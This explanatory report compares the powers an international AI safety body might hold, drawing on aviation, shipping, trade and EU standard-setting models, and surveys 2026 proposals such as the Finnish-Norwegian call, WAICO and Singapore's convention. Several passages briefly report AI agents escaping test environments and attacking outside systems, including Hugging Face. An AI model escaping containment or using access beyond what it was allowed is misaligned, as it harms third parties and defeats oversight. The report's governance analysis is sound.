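# Powers of an International AI Safety Body: Setting Standards or Acting on Them

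## What powers an international AI safety body could hold

States would set up an international AI safety body to manage the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Governments, companies and scientists have proposed many versions, which differ most in what the body could do to a state or company that ignored it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders signed, asks UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states". Other proposals would let the body punish rule-breakers or order a company to stop training a model.

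The usual argument for going beyond national law starts with harm that crosses borders. People in one country use AI systems from another, and a model that helps someone design a dangerous chemical or a cyberweapon can do damage anywhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a country's own rules may therefore fail to protect even its own people. States also compete. A government that expects AI to bring it wealth and military strength will worry that restraint at home will let a rival get ahead, and opponents of regulation already argue that it makes their country less competitive.

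Neither point proves that the world needs a new organisation. Ho and colleagues argue only that such a body may be valuable if the risks are global and one country's technical defences cannot contain them. There are also less demanding alternatives, several of which Maas and Villalobos (2023) describe at the start of their literature review, *International AI Institutions*. A large country can regulate at home and rely on its market or export controls to spread its rules abroad. States can also apply existing international law or extend the mandate of an existing agency, and Maas and Villalobos note that in recent years states have often preferred this to founding a new institution.

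### Five powers, from mild to intrusive

Convening is the mildest power. A body that holds it may call states to a meeting, sometimes after a specified event and by a set deadline, but the states decide what to do there. The G20, a club of large economies, does roughly this.

Setting standards is a slightly stronger power. A standard is a written specification of how to do or test something, and it is binding only when a law, treaty or contract requires it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes standards for food safety and labelling. They are widely recognised by countries, but the Commission cannot enforce them.

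A coordination-only body can do no more than convene, advise, share information and write standards. The power to act goes further, giving a body authority to do something to a state or company without asking for its consent each time.

Monitoring falls between setting standards and acting on them. It means collecting information on whether states or companies keep their promises. In its least demanding form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, goes further and reviews whether countries have adopted good regulations. The most demanding form for AI would send inspectors into large data centres, partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become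 harder as monitoring becomes more demanding.

Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks a rule, as the UN Security Council does when it sanctions a state.

The last power, licensing or halting, lets the body itself decide whether someone may train, test or release a particular AI system, and order them to stop. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency to approve every training run above a certain size. The precedent AI writers cite is the Atomic Development Authority, which the Baruch Plan proposed in 1946 but which was never created. It would have had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and most of those that discuss the plan treat it as a warning. Early Cold War tension and worries about sovereignty weakened support for the plan,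 and by one account the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

The ordering is rough. A government might well mind an unannounced inspection of a secret facility more than losing its vote in an assembly, even though the inspection counts as monitoring and the lost vote as a penalty.

### What makes a body's decisions count

International organisations with the same powers on paper can differ greatly in how far states must heed them, depending largely on whether their decisions are binding. Governments do not have to act on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science. Security Council Resolution 1540, however, requires every UN member to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the 15 states on the Council did not need the other members' consent to adopt it.

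The body's power also depends on whether states can opt out of its rules. Conventions of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization bind only the states that ratify them, so a government can avoid one by not ratifying it. States may also be able to opt out after a standard is adopted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, administers a treaty whose Article 38 requires states to give notice where their practice differs from an ICAO standard, which implies that some differences are expected.

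It also matters whether the member states or the organisation's own staff make the decisions. When the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) meet, all of them must agree, so each has a veto. The Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adopts most policies by qualified majority, with a subset of states acting for the whole membership, so a country can be outvoted. A secretariat such as the European Commission is even further from the control of any one government. Political scientists call handing over decisions in this way delegation.

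In *The International Authority Database*, Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021) measured the authority of a representative sample of 34 international organisations. They read more than 1,000 legal documents and coded what each organisation could do in each year up to 2013. Their measure has two parts.

Autonomy captures who decides and by what vote. Zürn and colleagues rank nine combinations, from an assembly of all members that needs unanimity (1) to an independent organ that decides by simple majority (9). Bindingness captures how far a decision limits what a state may do. For rules, it runs from no binding instrument (0) through instruments that bind only on some condition such as ratification (1) to directly binding ones (2), so part of the opt-out question sits inside this scale. For monitoring and enforcement, the coding looks at the instruments instead, for example whether the organisation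 may inspect on site or suspend a member. Zürn and colleagues then rescale both parts to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

$$\text{authority} = \sqrt{\text{autonomy} \times \text{bindingness}}$$

Because the formula multiplies its two parts, a low score on either one pulls the total down more than it would in an ordinary average. If an organisation's rules bind completely (1) but its members can block nearly everything (0.04), an ordinary average would give it 0.52, while the formula gives it 0.2. A zero on either part makes the whole score zero. Zürn and colleagues give two opposite examples. The IPCC has plenty of freedom to write what it finds, but its findings bind nobody. NATO's decisions bind its members tightly, but every member must first agree to them. An AI body that could issue binding orders only by consensus would, like NATO, be unable to act if any member objected.

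The database scores each organisation separately on seven functions. These are the averages across all organisations and years:

| Function | What the organisation does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Shapes which policies states take up | 0.45 |
| Norm interpretation | Settles disputes about what rules mean | 0.37 |
| Rule making | Adopts rules and policies | 0.32 |
| Knowledge generation | Gathers and processes information on the problem | 0.27 |
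| Enforcement | Imposes costs on states that break rules | 0.17 |
| Monitoring | Gathers information on whether states comply | 0.14 |
| Evaluation | Reviews its own operations | 0.02 |

States have been fairly willing to let organisations shape agendas and make rules, and much less willing to let them check or punish. Licensing is not among the seven functions. Monitoring scores below enforcement, which surprised Zürn and colleagues. The gap is small compared with the variation between organisations, so it is only weak evidence against the common assumption that states accept inspection more readily than punishment.

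These figures are an imperfect guide to AI. They measure formal rules, which can differ from the power organisations exercise in practice. The low monitoring score therefore shows how rarely states grant the power to monitor, not how well monitoring works where they have granted it. The sample also leaves out the IAEA and ICAO, two of the bodies that AI proposals most often cite as models. Security organisations seem to score especially low, which is a bad sign for an AI body if governments come to see AI as a security matter. That finding is a little uncertain, because the paper's text puts NATO in the lowest quarter for overall authority, while its ranking places NATO nineteenth of 33.

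### Two maps from 2023

In 2023 the idea of a new AI agency was spreading quickly, and both Maas and Villalobos and Ho and colleagues tried to chart the options. Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals and sorted them by function into seven models:

- building scientific consensus, as the IPCC does
- building political consensus and setting norms, as the G20 does
- coordinating policy and regulation, as ICAO does
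- enforcing standards or restrictions, with the IAEA as the standard example
- keeping things stable and responding to emergencies, as the Financial Stability Board does for finance
- joint research, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN
- distributing benefits and access, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does

The first four, like the five powers, run from weaker to stronger. Joint research and benefit sharing mostly help states rather than constrain them. The major exception is that some research proposals would give the joint project a monopoly, which means stopping everyone else.

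The review's labels are a poor guide to how much power a proposal involves. It lists two proposals under "coordination" that go far beyond it: a plan by Trager and colleagues to impose trade barriers on countries that fail an international certification, and one by Chowdhury for a body that could halt the use of a generative AI model. The IAEA appears under both coordination and enforcement.

Ho and colleagues, who included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific agreement about risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology. An AI Safety Project would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models.

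The group's grid matching functions to goals is more useful for choosing between standards and action. For harmonising national regulations, the group marks standard-setting "yes" and monitoring "no". For safe development and use, it marks standards "yes" and monitoring "maybe". For managing rivalry between states, it marks standards "no", but monitoring and control of inputs such as computing power "yes". These are judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A common standard solves most of the problem when countries want the same thing and merely do it differently. If each country can gain by quietly undercutting the others, they also need monitoring to know whether the standard is being followed.

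Both maps are now out of date because they predate the 2026 incidents in which AI systems got past their testing safeguards and into real-world systems. In 2023, Ho and colleagues could still treat data-centre inspections as something that "some observers" had asked about.

### A scale, with aviation in the middle

An international body can do more than publish standards without having the power to enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states and a governing Council of 36, develops the technical standards on which international aviation runs and also conducts audits. Yet it describes interpreting and implementing those standards as a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of national authorities. UNRIC's *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency*, an explainer from the UN's information service, says ICAO is "not a global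 regulator" and cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route.

A case from 2021 shows the limits of ICAO's powers. In May of that year, Belarus reportedly diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk, where an opposition journalist was among the passengers forced off the plane. ICAO said it was "strongly concerned" and called an urgent Council meeting, to be held four days after the incident. The penalties came from European Union leaders, who announced economic sanctions and plans to ban Belarusian airlines from their airspace.

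ICAO seems to be mainly a coordination body with an audit programme, though its founding treaty gives it somewhat more power than that. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* list two sanctions, both tied to the settlement of disputes between member states. The Assembly may suspend the vote of a state that defaults on its responsibilities. And if the Council decides that an airline is not conforming to a final decision in a dispute, every member state must keep that airline out of its airspace. So ICAO can trigger a real penalty, but it is a narrow one that comes at the end of a legal process, and the member states have to carry it out.

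In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law when Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 was shot down in 2014. According to ICAO (2025), this was the first time in the agency's 78-year history that the Council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between member states.

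## What governments, companies and scientists have proposed

By 2023, people proposing an international AI body were borrowing from the aviation and nuclear agencies. That May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with authority to inspect systems. Two months later, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, Secretary-General António Guterres backed a new UN body and compared it to those for nuclear energy, aviation safety and climate change, according to CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023).

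Because those bodies have very different powers, Guterres's endorsement of a new organisation left open nearly everything about what it could do. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted international rules flexible enough for each country to regulate AI in its own way, and accused unnamed developed countries of building "exclusive small clubs".

Guterres also promised a group of advisers, and the High-Level Advisory Body on AI started work in October 2023. Its members served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, according to the Chinese edition of their final report, the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024). They decided not to recommend an agency yet and preferred two lighter institutions, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance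 is a discussion open to every country.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August that these UN initiatives could not lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty on AI. Discussion of a treaty began there within five weeks.

### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly, Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It is a non-binding political statement. Thirteen of the 22 signatories lead European countries or institutions. The others come from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, 2026).

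Much of the text, which the President of Finland published in full, could be carried out without a new organisation. The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It is a little odd to ask this of companies, which can promise to test their models but can't make testing mandatory as a government can. The leaders also want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.

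The leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution", a cautiously worded request that a government could honour by studying the idea and deciding against it. They also ask states to "build on existing international mechanisms", which leaves room for extending an existing agency's mandate.

The institution would be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This covers two of the five powers, convening and standards, and part of a third, monitoring. How much of monitoring it covers depends on what "enable" means. The institution could publish test methods, train national inspectors or send its own inspectors. Almost any government would accept the first, but the last would mean letting foreigners into the most valuable data centres in the world. The wording allows all three, which probably helped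 it collect signatures.

Guterres welcomed the initiative and repeated its formula almost word for word. Hindustan Times correctly reported that the call does not establish an agency or a mandatory global testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate everything else.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Only one government proposal has become a treaty. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li Qiang, China's premier, had proposed the organization a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026), so it is outside the UN, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

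According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: developing AI that is available to all, expanding cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI, and dealing collectively with AI's risks. Article 3 restricts it to civilian AI and sets out its functions. WAICO is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, help countries build capacity, and encourage joint research and open-source development. It is also to "align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", promote global governance in step with the UN, and cooperate with other international organisations.

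On the articles Magliveras describes, WAICO is a coordination-only body. None of the listed functions lets it inspect a data centre, penalise a member or stop a training run. Magliveras suggests that it might still produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That seems optimistic, because aligning rules means persuading governments to change them, and a power to bind members would normally appear among the functions.

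WAICO's members can lose a vote, but mostly on matters where the result does not oblige them to do anything. This makes WAICO roughly the reverse of NATO as Zürn and colleagues described it. A Council of all members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of members for a quorum. If "every effort" at consensus fails, it can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.) Members' clearest obligation is to pay annual contributions. Withdrawal takes at least a year, and a member that gives notice still owes what it has not paid.

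The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that an organisation with three members would have a quorum of two, so two governments could run it. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Russia's government has also accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. If that acceptance counts as a ratification, only one more is needed.

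WAICO can draw on more sources of funding than treaty bodies usually can. Members pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, but WAICO may also accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals, and may earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they may not distort WAICO's purposes. These funding rules would matter much more if WAICO ever wrote safety standards for the companies that fund it.

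Any state may apply to join WAICO. Another eight had done so by August, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 members, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. In November, China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and their leaders also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, so some governments do not see the two as rivals.

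WAICO focuses more on building AI capacity than on safety. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for European readers, lists WAICO's priorities as building capacity, matching supply and demand, and supporting the UN. China's foreign ministry described the focus as practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. SESEC also observes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape standards or adopt Chinese ones. China is the exception, and its companies build the kind of model that the Finnish-Norwegian call is about.

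Jianyun Huang, a Chinese legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues for a much stronger WAICO in *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published on Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the signing. Huang wants a body that can set binding standards for high-risk AI, settle disputes and monitor whether members comply. Huang argues that developers will otherwise move to the country with the weakest rules, and that a model trained in one country can be in use in another within seconds.

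Huang expects states to accept all of this in stages. They would first sign a framework convention, a treaty of general duties, and then add protocols with specific obligations as they reached agreement. Separate facilities for sharing computing power and evaluating frontier models would each have their own protocol and voting rules. Like the real organisation, Huang's would stay out of military AI. But his design goes much further on binding standards and compliance monitoring than what the 29 states signed.

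### Paris, Barbados and Singapore

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France led, came out on 9 November 2026. Both states and companies signed it, unlike the other government initiatives. Global News names Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere among the companies. The declaration is non-binding and creates no organisation.

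The signatories want a common framework for managing the risks of AI development. They accept a principle of "responsibility and accountability" for everyone involved in AI, and they promise to share more information, with "early warning systems" for serious incidents in which AI threatens computer security or escapes control. They also call on governments to write laws that give companies certainty and protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

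The most concrete item is a public repository of non-sensitive information from risk assessments, in a standard format so that readers can compare models. Companies can currently describe the dangers of their own models in whatever terms they like. A shared format would make it harder to hide a bad result in vague language, but the information would still come from the companies. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits.

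In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a serious international summit on AI made sense "at the right moment" but that there was no time to prepare one for the General Assembly, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. He went a little further on 23 November, when he spoke in Barbados at what The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* called a special summit on AI safety. He asked member states to develop, "within the next year", a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

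A framework could be a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or a set of voluntary principles, and Guterres did not choose among them. According to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*, he suggested that the first step could be common safety standards, a system for evaluating risks, and minimum requirements for independent oversight.

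The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports his argument that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that AI companies should face the same standard. That is an argument for enforcement, but in aviation national regulators do most of the enforcing, and Guterres did not propose giving the job to the UN.

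Singapore has made the most specific proposal for a new treaty inside the UN. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. He would start with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and with cross-border incident reporting, because countries do not trust one another enough for more.

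Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators from many parties, has endorsed the convention. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, which urges the General Assembly to pass a resolution starting negotiations. The signatories argue that responsibility cannot rest only with the countries that build frontier models, because other countries are putting AI into government services and critical infrastructure but have no say in how companies build or release it.

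### What scientists and companies want

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body with a narrower job. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which drew on Reuters, the body would oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of advanced cyberattacks. Containment here means stopping a model under test from reaching systems outside the test. The scientists had an obvious reason to focus on containment, because in several incidents models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and compromised other people's computers.

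The scientists' letter contains one requirement that an inspector could check, which is that developers keep frontier models "air-gapped" (physically cut off from outside networks) at first and under independent oversight. The scientists also want the body to keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. Writing a month after six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, they argue that voluntary commitments by the industry are not enough. But they ask organisations to adopt strict containment immediately, "while governments work towards a more formal oversight regime", so their own standard would also be voluntary for now.

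The companies' proposals would give an international body about as much power as the governments' proposals would. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global governance body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. These are the functions of a coordination-only body, although the newspaper calls it a "watchdog", and they are much weaker than the inspections OpenAI's leaders had in mind in 2023. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed a US-led body for AI standards around the time of the 2026 G7 summit.

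The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

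Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked for common testing standards and incident notification. In addition, he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and "evaluation and verification systems" so that states could assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. His proposal therefore includes monitoring, like the Finnish-Norwegian call, while Altman's covers only standards and shared information.

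In Xinhua's account, neither Amodei nor Altman asked for a body that could order a company to stop, although Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown of AI development only days before and Altman had said that development needed to slow down. Altman also told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Companies and governments could agree to slow down without an international body that can order a halt, but each would need some way to know that the others had slowed down. Amodei's verification systems could provide that.

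At the same meeting, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. An autonomous AI agent had attacked his platform in July. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI, arguing that the greatest danger is that only a few companies and countries have powerful AI. Open-source AI is hard to combine with a body that restricts access to dangerous models, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

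### What comes next at the UN

The General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update, it is meant to build political support for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027. An informal plenary is a discussion, so starting negotiations on Singapore's convention would need a separate resolution.

Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, but his term ends at the end of 2026, so his successor will decide whether to keep the promise Guterres made. Digi24 reports that he will advise his successor to make sure that AI is properly regulated.

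### What the texts leave undefined

No government initiative defines a capability threshold, although the Finnish-Norwegian call would use one to decide when states must meet. Companies already have thresholds. OpenAI, for example, rates its models against "High" and "Critical" levels of cyber capability before release. An international body could adopt those ratings, but then a company would in effect decide whether governments had a reason to meet. If the body measured capabilities itself, it would need access to unreleased models. So even the seemingly mild power to convene states may depend on the power to monitor, which states have been much slower to grant.

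The trigger is just as vague. The 22 leaders do not say who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold, who would call the meeting, or how soon it would be held. Proposals that rely on incidents are also vague about which ones count. The Finnish-Norwegian call covers "serious" safety incidents, the scientists' registry covers "significant" ones, and Amodei would have states notify each other of incidents significant to global security. A model that escapes a test environment and reads a few harmless files might qualify under one of these descriptions and not another. A reporting system would not work well without the common definition Bengio requests, though the request looks modest.

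The proposals are least developed on what happens after an evaluation. If an evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and the company releases it anyway, nothing in the Finnish-Norwegian call, the Paris Call or Guterres's request settles whether anyone would have to respond. Singapore's convention could deal with this, but Biometric Update notes that it remains unsettled whether an international body would have enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments. It is also unclear whether one country would have to accept another's evaluation of a model.

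Some of the vagueness is deliberate, or at least normal. Governments often agree on a general aim before they negotiate the details, and a precise threshold written in 2026 could be obsolete before a treaty entered into force. But vague wording also means two leaders can sign the same text while expecting very different institutions.

### The proposals against the five powers

Scholars have been more willing to specify the stronger powers. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes, the state-backed organisations that test advanced models, pause dangerous development. A draft agreement on superintelligence would limit the size of training runs, and Trager and colleagues' plan for jurisdictional certification would add trade restrictions. In the table, a dash means a power is absent from a proposal or not central to it. The Paris Call has no body to hold powers,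 so its row shows what the signatories would do themselves.

| Proposal | Convene | Set standards | Monitor | Penalise | License or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Yes, at capability thresholds | Yes | "Enable verification" | — | — |
| WAICO, as signed | Yes, through its Council | Coordinates members' standards | — | — | — |
| WAICO, as Huang would design it | Yes | Yes, binding | Yes | Binding decisions, penalties unspecified | — |
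| Paris Call | — | Common risk framework | Shared risk assessments and incident warnings | — | — |
| Guterres's framework | — | Yes | Independent oversight, form undecided | — | — |
| Singapore's convention | — | Yes | Yes, with the IAEA as a reference point | Undecided | — |
| Scientists' letter | — | Yes, for containment | Incident registry and oversight | — | — |
| OpenAI's US-led body | Yes | Safety benchmarks | Information sharing only | — | — |
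| Altman at the Security Council | — | Yes | Incident reporting | — | — |
| Amodei at the Security Council | — | Yes | Yes, to verify commitments | — | — |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | — | Yes | Yes, through audits | — | Yes, can pause development |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | — | — | Yes | Yes | Yes, limits on training |

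## Setting standards, and how a standard becomes an obligation

Nearly all of these proposals include writing international standards for AI. A standard binds nobody by itself, so its effect depends on what governments have agreed to do once it exists. International agencies and the EU turn standards into obligations in several ways, which vary a lot in speed and in how easily a state can refuse.

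### Aviation: comply or give notice

ICAO, the aviation agency, manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. A panel of technical experts drafts each new one, and ICAO sends the draft to its member states for comment. The Air Navigation Commission, whose members are nominated by states for their technical knowledge, then makes a recommendation to the 36-member Council. ICAO says the process usually takes about two years from first proposal to adoption.

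Under Article 90 of ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, the Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes. States then have three months to register disapproval, but stopping the standard takes a majority of all 193. It becomes effective about four months after the vote, and states must apply it four months after that. The Council normally votes in March, according to ICAO's *What is the difference between the terms ‘Adopted’, ‘effective’ and ‘applicable’*, so a new standard usually applies from November.

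A state can therefore acquire a duty that it voted against or never voted on. But the duty is weak, because Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers different rules necessary. It must notify ICAO, which tells every other state. ICAO asks for this notice at least a month before the standard applies.

Huang argues in Völkerrechtsblog that this modest requirement produced near-universal adoption because states can see one another's departures from the standards. The rules on recognising certificates and licences probably also contributed. Under Article 33, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft that falls short must have the shortfall listed on its certificate, and under Article 40 it needs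 permission from each state it enters. So if a country opts out of an important standard, its airlines may be unable to fly abroad.

AI has no equivalent, because people can use a foreign model over the internet without its developer asking their government for permission. An AI agency that copied only Article 38 would receive notices when states departed from its standards, but states would have much less reason to comply.

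### Shipping: silence counts as consent

At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, a state that wants to refuse a new standard must object by a deadline. Under the Safety of Life at Sea Convention of 1974, a committee open to all parties adopts most technical amendments by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Parties then normally have two years to object, and never less than one. Six months after that period ends, the amendment enters into force and binds every party that has not objected.

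A state that objects before the deadline is not bound by the amendment. The amendment fails for everyone if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' combined merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage.

Governments chose this procedure because the old one barely worked. Under the 1960 version of the convention, two-thirds of the parties had to explicitly accept each amendment, and they were so slow to respond that amendments piled up without entering into force. An AI treaty could easily copy the deadline, but it would be harder to find a substitute for tonnage. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but so much of it is in the United States that the US government might have a veto.

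### Trade law: voluntary standards with legal weight

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives weight to standards that other bodies write. Its agreement on food safety names the Codex Alimentarius Commission as one such body. If a government follows a Codex standard, its rule is presumed lawful, but a stricter rule needs a scientific justification. A parallel agreement on technical barriers to trade covers products in general and requires governments to base their product rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose.

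Peru used that agreement to win a case against the EU in 2002. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters, but a Codex standard let sellers use it for other species with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's judges held that the EU should have based its rule on the Codex standard. Votes in Codex can therefore matter a great deal, even though its standards are voluntary. In 1995 its members adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, and the United States then relied on those limits when it challenged Europe's ban on hormone-treated meat.

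Trade law restrains governments whose regulations obstruct trade, but a country with no rules on AI safety doesn't violate it. This is a serious weakness because the main worry about frontier models is that some governments will do too little. A model that customers use over the internet also looks more like a service than a product, and the WTO's agreement on services gives international standards a smaller role than its rules on goods do.

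### European law: adoption by reference

The EU writes general requirements into law and leaves the technical detail to standards. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow the work as observers without votes.

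Once the standards bodies finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a cited standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat them as complying with the part of the law it covers. Companies may use other methods but must prove these meet the legal requirements, as Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* explains. The standard is formally voluntary, but ignoring it is expensive, especially for a small company. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the standard is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

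The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines just one of its commitments, on who inside a company manages systemic risk. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risk and for providing assurance, but a company could easily sign without knowing exactly what this means. The report uses legal methods of interpretation to work that out and then supplies a detailed checklist.

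An implementing act, a form of secondary EU law, could give the code "general validity" across the EU, so its force would no longer depend on signatures. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission for its reasoning on whether to adopt one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

### One containment standard by each route

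Suppose governments want developers to isolate AI agents capable of serious cyberattacks while testing them, as the scientists' letter proposed. Biometric Update reports that the July attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI agents that had escaped an evaluation, and that Anthropic's systems reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access.

A simple standard might require a test network with no physical connection to the outside and forbid giving the agent working passwords for real systems. The developer would have to keep a full log, and someone outside the test team would have to confirm the isolation before the test began. In this example, drafting starts in January 2027.

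Under ICAO's procedure, the vote would come around January 2029 and the standard would apply from about September that year. These dates assume that an AI agency with ICAO's rules already exists, but governments would first have to negotiate and ratify a treaty to create one. The standard would bind member states, which would have to write it into national law before it bound any company. A state that refused to adopt the standard would have to notify the agency of how its own practice differed.

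Under shipping's procedure, and with the same two years of drafting, the period for objections would end in January 2030 at the earliest and the standard would enter into force that July. A state would have to comply unless it objected before the January deadline.

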